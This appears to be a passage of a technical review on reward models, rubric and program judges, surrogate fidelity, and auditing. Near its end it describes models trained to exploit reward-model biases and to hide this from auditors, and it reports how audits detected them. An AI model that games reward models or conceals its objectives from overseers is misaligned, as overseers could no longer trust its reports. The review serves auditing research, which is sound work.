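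Accuracy rose sharply from one rubric stage to the next. One explanation is that the reward model, which is used to train chatbots, has no gates. It may treat harm as one fault among many, which a helpful enough answer can outweigh.

The other explanation is that the judge applied the gates badly. In a set of 1,000 pairs, harm might decide the reward model's choice in ten, and a gate might correct the judge's verdict in five of those. If the judge also triggers the gate by mistake in 20 ordinary pairs, reversing ten correct verdicts, accuracy falls by half a percentage point. Training would then remove the gate from the rubric even though the reward model has one.

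Sodhi and colleagues lean towards this second explanation, since they call the gates brittle and easy to misapply. Experiments that had no reward model to imitate support their view. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics as the reward to train a model to answer medical questions. In one version, the judge checked each criterion separately and a fixed formula added up the weighted results. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. On a medical benchmark, the single score led to better models with both sets of rubrics (0.311 against 0.256, and 0.319 against 0.298). Judges may work better when they can balance the criteria themselves. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights offer more transparency and control.

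Judges also make many mistakes on single criteria. On the harder part of the benchmark *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o judged only 56% of them correctly. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones have some of the same trouble. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges apply a rule separately from how well they read a response. Their rule allowed a judge to name a winner only if one response was better on some criterion and worse on none. When the judges received the exact result for each criterion, models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 cases where the criteria conflicted. When the judges had to work out the results themselves from real responses, GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, named a winner in 16 of 45 cases that human raters had agreed were conflicts.

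ARGO's judge is a reasoning model too, so it could probably cap a score at 3 when told to. Deciding whether a response would help someone cause harm would have been harder.

None of this rules out the first explanation, but an auditor could test it without a judge. They would pair a refusal with a series of harmful answers, each better written and more complete than the last, and run every pair through the reward model. The model should score the refusal higher in every pair if harm is decisive, but should start to score the harmful answer higher at some point if harm is just another fault. That point would show how much helpfulness it takes to outweigh the harm.

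### What the judge adds

The later rubrics leave most trade-offs to the judge, so more of the surrogate's behaviour comes from a component that nobody can read. For example, Population B's final rubric includes both accuracy and fluency but gives no weights, so it doesn't determine whether a more accurate response should beat a more fluent one. The excerpts also conflict in places. One line requires a response to match the user's language, while another allows a mismatch if the response reads naturally.

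Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for when a judge picks a winner that the rubric doesn't determine, without declaring the extra assumption. GPT-6.1-sol did this in 29.8% of 400 conflicts presented as ordinary text, with no rule for resolving trade-offs. Six open models without reasoning did it in between 9% and 81% of 1,345 conflicts, even when the instructions forbade it and supplied the exact result for each criterion. In 577 of these cases, the judge chose the same response after the two responses swapped places. That response always won on more criteria, so the judges were applying a majority rule even though the instructions had ruled it out.

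Findeis and colleagues measured how well two judges, with and without extracted principles, matched the AlpacaEval labels, which is the comparison missing from ARGO. They then repeated the test with every label reversed.

| Agreement with the labels | No principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original labels | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o, reversed labels | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, original labels | 64.9% | 67.4% |
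| GPT-3.5-Turbo, reversed labels | 35.9% | 39.5% |

On the original labels, GPT-4o did slightly better without the principles, so its 68.5% agreement is almost no evidence about whether they are a good description. The reversed labels are more informative because there the principles raised GPT-4o's agreement by about 40 points, which can only have come from the text. GPT-3.5-Turbo barely changed when given the same principles, apparently because its own preferences were too strong, so the same text produced two very different surrogates.

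A weak judge model can give the same verdict even when a criterion is changed to mean its opposite. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers but left the answers unchanged. A perfect judge would have reversed every verdict. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so for 16.8% of one chatbot's answers and 32.2% of another's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since another small model wrote them, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures. Judges' scores can also depend on details that carry no meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that scores shifted when the numbers on a scale ran in the opposite order, although the description of each level stayed the same.

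An auditor therefore needs the exact judge, its prompt and its settings as well as the rubric. To see how much the rubric's text contributes, the auditor could repeat the run without a rubric, with the criteria reversed, and with a different judge. If the verdicts hardly change in the first two tests, the rubric has little effect on them. Replacing the judge with a Python program would remove the ambiguity, but would also lose the judge's ability to understand what it reads.

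### Editing a rubric

Sodhi and colleagues list two main limits. First, ARGO learns one rubric per domain, which is too coarse where people want different things from different kinds of text. They suggest combining shared criteria with prompt-specific ones. Second, they don't know whether deleting an unwanted preference from a rubric would produce a better-behaved model. To find out, a team would have to edit the rubric, train a model with it as the reward, and measure both the targeted behaviour and any new problems.

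Simply deleting the line that excuses minor inaccuracies may well fail, because the judge might still favour concrete deliverables without it. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a judge's verdict on one criterion also shifts with the other criteria it evaluates at the same time, so a deletion could change how the judge applies the remaining lines. Editing the description of the original reward model would also have no effect if that model stays in use.

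The nearest evidence comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who removed all the criteria describing common pitfalls, such as giving misinformation. The trained model's score on the medical benchmark rose slightly, from 0.372 to 0.384. They suspect that the pitfall criteria, which a language model had written, were too generic to catch real mistakes. We also can't tell from an overall score whether the model made more of the specific mistakes those criteria were meant to prevent.

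## Python programs in place of a language-model judge

A rubric needs a language model to apply it, and that model's own preferences affect the judgements. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) introduces PAJAMA (Program-As-a-Judge Automated Model Assessment), in which a language model writes judging criteria once, as Python functions, and an ordinary computer then runs them on every pair of answers. Huang and colleagues mainly wanted judging to be fast and cheap, but they also present the programs as code that people can read and edit.

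### From ten rubrics to one verdict

PAJAMA builds a separate committee of programs for each dataset.

1. Write the programs. Claude Opus 4.6 receives one rubric and ten example pairs with their correct verdicts, and writes a function that scores a single response. The ten rubrics yield 80 functions in all.
2. Discard any function whose text closely resembles an earlier one.
3. Rescale each program's scores to run from 0 to 1, because one program may score out of 10 and another out of 100.
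4. Turn scores into votes. Each program votes for the response it scores higher, or abstains if the difference is below a threshold. The threshold is whichever value between 0 and 0.14 makes that program most accurate on a small set of labelled pairs.
5. Drop programs that do worse than guessing on those pairs, and keep the most accurate of the rest. This leaves between 8 and 21 programs.
6. Combine the votes, giving more weight to programs that seem more accurate. A statistical model estimates each program's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others.
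7. Optionally, send uncertain pairs to a language model.

The rubrics cover relevance, readability, completeness, signs of factual accuracy, logical structure, conciseness, visible reasoning, expressions of uncertainty, formatting and specific evidence. Here is a function in the same style for the last of these, shorter than a real one:

```
import re

def judging_function(query, response):
    text = response.lower()
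    numbers = len(re.findall(r"\d+", text))
    asked = set(re.findall(r"[a-z]{4,}", query.lower()))
    shared = sum(word in text for word in asked)
    vague = text.count("it depends") + text.count("various factors")
    return 2 * min(numbers, 3) + shared - 3 * vague
```

The program gives two points for each number in the response (up to three numbers) and one point for each longer word from the question, and subtracts three points for each vague phrase. In the question "How long should I boil an egg?", the longer words are "long", "should" and "boil".

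| Response | Numbers | Question words | Vague phrases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil it for 7 minutes for a soft yolk or 10 for a firm one. | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| It depends on how long you like to boil it. | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

If this program's scores run from −4 to 16 across the dataset, rescaling turns 5 into 0.45 and −1 into 0.15. The difference of 0.30 is well above a threshold of, say, 0.05, so the program votes for the first response.

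Suppose two other programs vote for the second response. The estimated accuracies are 75% for this program and 60% and 55% for the others. If the programs make mistakes independently, the odds in favour of the first response are

(0.75/0.25) / [(0.60/0.40) × (0.55/0.45)] = 1.64

or a probability of 62%. The first response wins, although two of the three programs voted against it. A user who wanted at least 70% confidence would send this pair to a language model.

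### Accuracy and speed

Huang and colleagues first tested the programs without help from a language model. They picked a winner at random in the 3.4% of pairs where the committee gave no verdict.

| Dataset | Who chose the correct answer | Programs | OLMo-2-13B | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.13% | 85.68% | 95.08% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.78% | 95.08% | 96.42% |
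| PandaLM | People | 70.38% | 75.17% | 82.64% |
| MultiPref | People | 72.23% | 58.76% | 68.35% |
| Preference-700K | People and language models | 67.82% | 66.26% | 72.12% |
| Average over all pairs | | 78.11% | 79.70% | 85.72% |
| Pairs judged per second | | 439 | 9.3 | 0.1 |

The programs came within two points of OLMo-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and ran 47 times faster. They were 7.6 points behind GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025. Using Claude to write a set of 80 programs cost about $7.

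JudgeLM and Prometheus supply 57% of the test pairs, and accuracy on those pairs means agreement with GPT-4. On MultiPref, where the correct answer is the majority choice of four human annotators, the programs beat both models in the table. Huang and colleagues removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, so the test contains fewer close calls than real use would.

The quality of the programs depends on which model writes them and whether it is given the rubrics. GPT-4o's programs scored 72.82% on JudgeLM. Claude's scored 81.13% with the rubrics. Without them, Claude's programs scored only 66.62%, because many repeated the same logic.

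### Reward models trained on the programs' verdicts

The verdicts can also serve as training labels. Huang and colleagues took 20,000 pairs from Prometheus and trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as a reward model, once on GPT-4's labels and once on the programs' labels. They did the same with JudgeLM. They tested all four reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better response, where guessing scores 50%.

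| RewardBench category | Prometheus, GPT-4 labels | Prometheus, program labels | JudgeLM, GPT-4 labels | JudgeLM, program labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 68.44 | 79.33 | 67.88 | 67.88 |
| Chat Hard | 38.82 | 30.04 | 38.82 | 44.52 |
| Reasoning | 55.70 | 60.58 | 65.13 | 72.91 |
| Safety | 45.95 | 53.38 | 58.24 | 60.95 |
| Average | 52.23 | 55.83 | 57.52 | 61.57 |

The program labels gave the better average both times, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But on Prometheus, the hard chat score fell from 38.82 to 30.04. The true fall is probably larger, because the printed 38.82 is identical to the JudgeLM figure and looks like a copying error. The project page for *Codifying the Judge* gives 40.79, and the paper's own results for the six parts of hard chat also work out to 40.79.

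About two-thirds of the fall comes from pairs in which a correct response is set against a polished response to a slightly different instruction. The reward model chose the correct response in 39.55% of these pairs with GPT-4's labels and in 14.93% with the programs' labels. A polished answer on nearly the right topic would score well on word overlap and readability. The programs' labels do not always lower the score, however. On JudgeLM, they raised it on the same pairs from 35.07% to 44.78%.

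The safety scores of 53.38 and 60.95 beat the comparison but are close to guessing. The comparison makes the programs look better than they are, as the pairs about dangerous requests show. In these pairs, the reward model should prefer a refusal to an answer that complies. When trained on GPT-4's labels for Prometheus, it did so in only 10% of pairs. Training on the programs' labels raised this to 52%, which is almost no preference either way. With JudgeLM, the figures were 45% for GPT-4's labels and 50% for the programs'. The reward model trained on the programs' JudgeLM labels did much better on offensive requests, choosing correctly in 92% of pairs.

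Huang and colleagues compared reward models trained this way with the same small model trained on GPT-4's labels. The result supports a narrower statement than their claim that these reward models outperform frontier models on reasoning and safety.

These reward models are neural networks, so training one on labels from readable programs doesn't make it readable. On Prometheus, the reward model reached 92.20% accuracy, and the programs that labelled its training data reached 88.78%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 3.4% of the test pairs, and nobody can identify those pairs by reading the programs.

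### What word counts miss in a harmful answer

None of PAJAMA's ten rubrics covers harm. An earlier version, described in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025), did have a safety criterion, but its programs detected harmful content by calling a fine-tuned BERT model, another neural network that nobody can read. The 2026 version allows only standard Python tools, so a program has to work from the words and punctuation of the response.

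The function for specific evidence shows the difficulty. Suppose someone writes: "I'm allergic to penicillin. What can I take for strep throat?"

| Response | Numbers | Question words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take amoxicillin, 500 mg twice a day for 10 days, for strep throat. | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Ask a doctor about azithromycin, since amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first response is dangerous for this person, yet it wins by the same margin as the good answer about eggs. To mark it down, a program would need the information that amoxicillin is a penicillin, which neither the question nor the response states.

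A program can include domain knowledge if someone anticipates the need for it. *ExecRubrics* (2026) uses a language model to convert written rubrics into Python. For a question that mentions a penicillin allergy, the code can reward answers that recommend other antibiotics and penalise answers that recommend amoxicillin without a warning. This works because the rubric is specific to the question. A general-purpose program would need a list of every dangerous combination of allergy and drug.

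Text similarity has a related weakness. "Take it with alcohol" and "Do not take it with alcohol" have a cosine similarity of 0.82 when measured by word counts, where 1 means identical counts, despite having opposite meanings. A program can search for "not", but it would then have to determine what the word applies to.

Several of the rubrics also favour good instructions for something dangerous over a short refusal, because they reward complete coverage, visible steps and concrete details.

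### Sending uncertain pairs to a language model

Huang and colleagues deal with the programs' limits by having a language model judge a pair when the votes conflict or the combined probability is close to 50%.

Combining the programs with a fallback model can be more accurate than using either alone. With OLMo-3-7B as the fallback, accuracy peaked at 82.20% when the model judged 42% of the pairs, compared with 78.11% for the programs alone and 81.63% for the model alone. The combination also ran more than twice as fast as the model alone. With Qwen2.5-14B, a stronger fallback, accuracy kept rising as the model judged more pairs, from 84.76% when it judged 42% of them to 87.70% when it judged them all. With a fallback like this, a team that cares most about accuracy has a reason to use the programs as little as possible.

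The programs' uncertainty is a good indicator of which pairs to send to a language model. When the share sent to Qwen2.5-14B rose from 3% to 13%, overall accuracy rose by 2.7 points, so the model was right about 28 percentage points more often than the programs on the added pairs. On the fifth of pairs where the programs were most confident, the model's advantage was only about four points.

This means that the component an auditor can't read decides the hardest cases, and its biases return in those cases. Each program scores one response at a time, so the order of the two responses can't affect the programs' verdict. But Qwen2.5-14B reversed 40% of its verdicts when Huang and colleagues swapped the order of responses of equal quality.

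Routing also relies on the programs being uncertain about difficult pairs, but they can be confidently wrong. In the penicillin example, the difference of 0.30 produces a firm vote for the dangerous answer. If most of the other programs also reward detail and direct instructions, the pair never reaches the language model. An auditor could check how often this happens by running the committee on pairs that include a known dangerous response and counting the confident mistakes.

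### Patching the programs

Since the programs are ordinary code, people can correct them. Huang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a coding agent, eight programs from the Prometheus committee and asked it to remove four known biases. To measure each bias, they took two responses of matching quality and altered one by adding decorative formatting, fake or irrelevant citations, gendered phrasing or padding. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the alteration changed the verdict. The biased win rate is the share in which the altered response won.

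| Bias | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Biased win rate before | Biased win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 23.13% | 13.74% | 48.92% | 53.28% |
| Citations | 20.30% | 17.29% | 47.10% | 43.17% |
| Gendered phrasing | 7.69% | 3.70% | 46.27% | 36.17% |
| Padding | 9.34% | 3.25% | 16.84% | 9.68% |

On average, both measures improved. Some likely causes of the biases were also easy to find, because one rubric includes an instruction for Claude to reward lists and headers, and another lists citations as a sign of reliability. After the agent deleted the bonuses for numbered lists, bullet points and headers that end in a colon, formatting changed fewer verdicts, but the formatted response won more often.

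One possible explanation is that the win rate includes pairs that the response would have won without the formatting. If every flip favoured the formatted response, its plain version would have won 48.92 − 23.13 = 25.8% of pairs before the patch and 53.28 − 13.74 = 39.5% after it. Formatting would matter less, as intended, but the patch would also have changed how the committee scores plain text. Alternatively, formatting may have helped a response in some programs and hurt it in others, and the patch may have removed more of the harm than the help. Huang and colleagues don't report the plain versions' win rate, which would help narrow down the explanation.

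When two responses are equally good, a judge that ignored formatting should choose the formatted one about half the time, so a biased win rate of 53.28% is not alarming in itself. A lower rate isn't always better, because a very low one could mean that the judge penalises formatting.

The result still shows the limits of editing readable code. A reader can find a bonus and delete it, but the effect on verdicts depends on the rest of that program, the seven other programs, the thresholds and the weights, so someone has to run the committee again to find out what changed. They should also check ordinary pairs, because a patch could lower the flip rate by making the programs less sensitive to everything. Huang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the patched committee. The agent's instructions named the same four biases that the test measured, so the results don't cover biases missing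 from the list, such as a preference for flattery.

### Stated logic and actual verdicts

For PAJAMA, Claude wrote programs setting out how a response should be judged, and Huang and colleagues kept the ones that best matched preference labels from GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo or people. They describe this as distilling a language model's decision logic into programs. But unlike OpenAI's researchers, who fitted rubrics to a reward model, they didn't fit the programs to Claude's verdicts.

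Committees of 50 programs drawn at random averaged about 71%, compared with 78% for those selected for accuracy. The final committee therefore reflects both Claude's stated criteria and other judges' preferences. It can replace a language-model judge, but it is not evidence of how Claude or any other model judges.

Most of the evidence suggests that a model's stated criteria are a poor guide to its verdicts, though this isn't settled. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models how often they would do things such as give in to a user's pushback, then measured what they did. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with the behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The study didn't test judging, but if its result carries over, a model that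 writes a judging program mostly supplies a general idea of what a good answer looks like.

Judges' explanations also leave out factors that affect their verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one response as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the "newer" response, but its written justifications never mentioned the dates. Huang and colleagues based their rubrics partly on the reasons that language-model judges gave for their verdicts, and those reasons would not have revealed a preference like this one.

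Even the scores a judge gives on separate criteria may not account for its overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, proposed a measure of this called schematic adherence. An analyst fits the equation

overall verdict = b0 + b1·(score on criterion 1) + b2·(score on criterion 2) + … + error

and calculates R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the criteria explain. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, and the analyst uses the better fit. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), R² ranges from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. Random variation in the verdicts also lowers R², so a low value doesn't prove that a judge has a hidden criterion.

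*Self-Interpretability* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to give particular weights to the attributes of the options it chose between, then asked it what weights it used. Its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the true weights. The correlation was only 0.10 when they asked the original GPT-4o about the same decisions, so the fine-tuned model was not just guessing what anyone would prefer. Models can apparently report some of what drives their choices, but a correlation of 0.54 leaves a lot unexplained.

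### Measuring fidelity

To find out whether programs describe a particular judge, someone would need to compare them with that judge's verdicts:

1. Run the judge on several thousand pairs, with each pair in both orders, and repeat some of the runs.
2. Use some of its verdicts, instead of the preference labels, to set the thresholds, select the programs and weight the votes.
3. Measure how often the programs match the judge on the remaining pairs.
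4. Report separately the pairs on which the judge disagrees with the preference labels.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, language-model judges' agreement between their first and second runs ranged from 0.643 to 0.977. This limits how closely a Python program can match a judge, because no program can reliably predict verdicts that change between runs.

Step 4 is needed because two accurate judges will often agree even if they work differently. If a judge is right on 88% of pairs, the programs are right on 78%, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.88 × 0.78 + 0.12 × 0.22 = 71% of pairs. The judge's mistakes are more informative than the overall agreement rate, because programs that had reproduced its logic would tend to make the same mistakes.

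*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) explains the verdicts of two models that detect harmful text, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. The method first explains single decisions. When a judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking, the explanation listed the reasons for the verdict (cutting off heads) and against it (the cooking context). The method then merges many of these explanations into general rules. The paper compares these rules with a decision tree that looks only at individual words and is closer to PAJAMA's programs than the rules are.

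The rules matched the judges' decisions on between 57% and 98% of texts, depending on the judge and dataset. The word-based tree was far less consistent. On two sets of harmful requests, it matched Granite Guardian on 22% and 34% of texts but LlamaGuard on 99% of both. The 99% is weak evidence that the tree learned LlamaGuard's criteria, because a tree that always answered "harmful" would closely match any judge that flags nearly everything. On XSTest, which mixes safe and unsafe requests, the tree matched LlamaGuard on 63% of texts, slightly more than the rules' 60%. But its F1 score was only 0.08, compared with 0.66 for the rules. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the texts that the judge flags and raises few false alarms. The tree agreed with LlamaGuard mainly about harmless texts, so an auditor who saw only the 63% would have missed its failure on the harmful ones.

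Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They showed 18 coworkers either the rules or the tree and asked them to predict a judge's decisions on ten requests. Participants were right 60% of the time with the rules and 58% with the tree, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Huang and colleagues report no such test for PAJAMA, where a reader would have to combine the weighted votes of up to 21 programs.

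## Simplified models that agree on test data and differ elsewhere

The distilled optimisers that produced invalid returns in new environments failed visibly. A surrogate can also keep giving plausible outputs that no longer match the teacher's, and nobody will notice without running both. Every fidelity figure describes the match on one set of inputs, so it no longer applies if someone later draws the inputs differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reflects this by defining an explanation as a surrogate estimated from a finite number of queries. Under this definition, the analyst has to specify how to draw the queries, which forms of surrogate to consider and how to measure the error.

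### Matching brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models, simplified one part of each, and checked how often the simplified version made the same predictions as the original when the inputs changed.

The main task was to complete strings of brackets such as `([]{})`, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the latest unclosed bracket. One way is to track the depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and then look back for the latest opening bracket at the current depth. The trained models appeared to work roughly this way.

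They looked back using attention. Each position in the string has a query and a key, both lists of 32 numbers, and the model attends most to the positions whose keys best match the current query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most. They kept the first few directions and discarded the rest.
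- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups of similar ones. They replaced each key or query with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training strings. The third needs no data.

Cutting the 32 numbers to four left nearly 100% of the predictions unchanged on strings whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. An auditor would probably have accepted that simplified model. But its predictions often differed from the original's on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. They also matched less closely on strings with deeper nesting than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

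When the simplified models looked at the wrong bracket, its depth usually differed from the correct depth by an even number. The simplification had kept whether a depth was odd or even but lost precision about the exact depth. To see how such a loss can escape notice, suppose a simpler case in which a copy of the model knows only whether a depth is odd or even. At an odd depth, it looks for the latest opening bracket at any odd depth.

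| String so far | Current depth | Bracket to close | Bracket the copy finds | Copy's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `([]` | 1 | `(` | `(` | `)`, correct |
| `([{}]` | 1 | `(` | `{` | `}`, wrong |

In strings nested no more than two deep, an odd depth is always 1, and an even depth is always 2 when there is a bracket to close, so the copy never makes a mistake. No test on such strings, however large, could distinguish it from a model that tracks the exact depth.

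Simplifying the models with SVD and clustering made them look worse at handling new strings than they were. Underestimating how well a model handles new inputs is unsafe in an audit. Suppose a reward model's bonus for flattery carries over to languages missing from the fitting data, but the surrogate's bonus doesn't. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the problem affects only the languages already tested.

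One-hot attention erred in the other direction. It was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper strings and matched it well on everything else. On the deeper strings, the original sometimes gave most attention to the right bracket but enough to other brackets to get the answer wrong. The simplification removed the attention to other brackets, which hid a cause of the original's mistakes. Fitting it on better data would not have helped, because one-hot attention is not fitted to data.

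### Predicting computer code

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. This time they used SVD to simplify one attention head (a unit that draws on earlier text) at a time. The simplified models consistently matched the originals less closely on the three unfamiliar languages than on Java.

The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to copy earlier text, left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby text. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the next bracket. Some input changes therefore do little to reduce a surrogate's agreement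 with the original model, but it's hard to predict which ones.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that more varied fitting data might close some of the gaps. However, SVD would still discard a feature that accounts for little of the variation in the data, even if that feature matters a great deal on new inputs. Symbolic regression has the same weakness. Friedman and colleagues also used small models and left most of each network intact. A formula or rubric that replaces a whole teacher can differ from it in more ways.

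Later work both repeats and qualifies the result. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features people can try to label. Researchers fitted one to a small network's activity on ordinary data, and it became steadily less faithful to the network as they shifted the inputs further from that data. A version that adapts to the shift stayed almost fully faithful, which helps if the auditor has some idea of what the new inputs will be.

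*Certified Circuits* (2026) is also encouraging. It looks for circuits, the subsets of an image classifier's parts that handle one class of object. Circuits certified as stable generally changed less than others when researchers repeated the search on shifted images, although the results varied widely on one dataset.

A surrogate can closely match a network's outputs and still miss the structure that makes the network accurate. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports this for some linear surrogates, which predicted less accurately than the networks they matched and, in some cases, less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

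### A model with a planted objective

Friedman and colleagues could compare the surrogate with the original on inputs of their choice, but an auditor often doesn't know which inputs to try. One way to test an audit is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with a model that exploits flaws in reward models and hides this.

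Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training and repeat it on Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Train the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour recipes that include chocolate, Python variables written in camelCase and answers about sport that ask for the user's favourite team. They also penalise advice to see a doctor.
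2. Train the model to exploit the biases. Marks and colleagues used example responses followed by reinforcement learning. In the replication, the model learned from preference pairs in which the better response exploited more biases. Both teams left five biases out of this step.
3. Train the model to hide what it is doing. This also fits one of the 52 biases, which is that reward models give extremely low scores to responses that admit to flaws in the training process.

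The replicated model also exploited the five omitted biases. It had apparently learned to aim for high scores from reward models in general, as well as the particular habits that training rewarded.

Four human teams then investigated the original model, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, according to Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the success rate to 42%.

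| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Questioning by an AI interrogator | Almost no confessions from the replicated model, even when the interrogator knew the secret |
| Making the model write the user's next message | Revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples from the original, almost none from the replication |
| Making the model continue a text about "the assistant" | 11.4% from the original, almost none from the replication |
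| Searching the training data | Key to the agents' successes |
| Interpretability tools | Key to the agents' successes; in the replication, one internal feature was active where the model exploited a bias |

The last two methods need access that a query-only audit doesn't have, but looking inside a model isn't always the best way to audit it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which outperformed every interpretability tool. That tool uses another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

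Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a method can pass one test with planted behaviour and fail another. Models trained on documents about their behaviour, and then only mildly trained against confessing, were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across the tools. Models trained on example conversations, with stronger training against confessing, were the hardest, at 22.2%.

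Plain-language evidence was not always enough either. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent received summaries that described exactly this, but it mistook the behaviour for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer. Someone reading a rubric could misread an accurate line in the same way.

### What a distilled rubric would have needed to contain

Neither set of auditors had a distilled reward to read. In the replication, the reward was already close to a rubric. A classifier checked which of the listed biases could apply to a response, and the response earned one point for each of those it exploited. A faithful distilled version would therefore need about 50 conditional rules, such as "if the response is a recipe, reward chocolate" and "if the question is about health, penalise advice to see a doctor".

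Rules about common material would be the easiest to recover. One bias applies to any response that contains numbers, so ordinary conversations would provide plenty of examples. Nine others each apply only to responses in a particular language. A rubric fitted to English conversations would omit the rules for other languages and still be just as accurate on new English conversations. Inverse Constitutional AI usually keeps about five principles, so it would leave out most of the list.

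A Python program could express many of these rules more precisely than a rubric, since it can count camelCase names or search a recipe for chocolate. But a language model working from any of PAJAMA's ten rubrics would not write a function that checks for chocolate.

The line about responses that admit to flaws in training would be the most valuable, because an auditor who read it would know not to trust the model's account of itself.

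Even a perfect description of the reward would not fully describe the model. Sheshadri and colleagues removed every training pair to which the five omitted biases could apply. A rubric fitted to the remaining pairs would contain nothing about those biases, yet the finished model exploited them. An auditor could learn from the rubric what training had rewarded, but would still have to find out what the model had learned from training.

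### Planted biases in reward models

A direct test of distillation would be to plant several biases in a reward model, some common and some rare, and ask people who don't know about them to distil the model into a rubric or program. The test should also include an unaltered reward model, to show how often readers find biases that aren't there. No published study appears to have done this, but three from 2026 come close.

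In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a task of recommending one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They planted a bias by changing some of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice, then fitted neural reward models and a weighted rubric to the resulting labels. As the planted bias grew, language models trained with the neural rewards made more stereotypical recommendations, while those trained with the rubric barely changed.

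The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender, but no item could record which gender benefited, so it had little capacity to learn the stereotype. This helps a team that wants to replace a neural reward model, but it is a problem for a team that wants to explain one, because the same rubric fitted to a biased model's verdicts would probably leave out most of the bias. The only sign of the omission might be poor agreement between the two on pairs about jobs.

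The rubric worked much better when it had an item for the problem. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted it to the preferences of Gemma, Google's language model, it gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the principles behind those preferences discourage it. They could see this in the list of weights and correct it. However, they used only 89 of the rubric's 329 items, because many of the others described behaviour that rarely or never arose in their data. The data can't provide reliable weights for such items, even if they describe the most serious harms.

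*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search for biases in a reward model, but the search doesn't produce a surrogate for the whole model. A language model looks at sampled responses with their scores and guesses which attributes the reward model favours. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. The search keeps attributes that raise the reward but make the response worse according to a separate judge, then tries variations on them. Wang and colleagues planted biases to check how many the search would recover.

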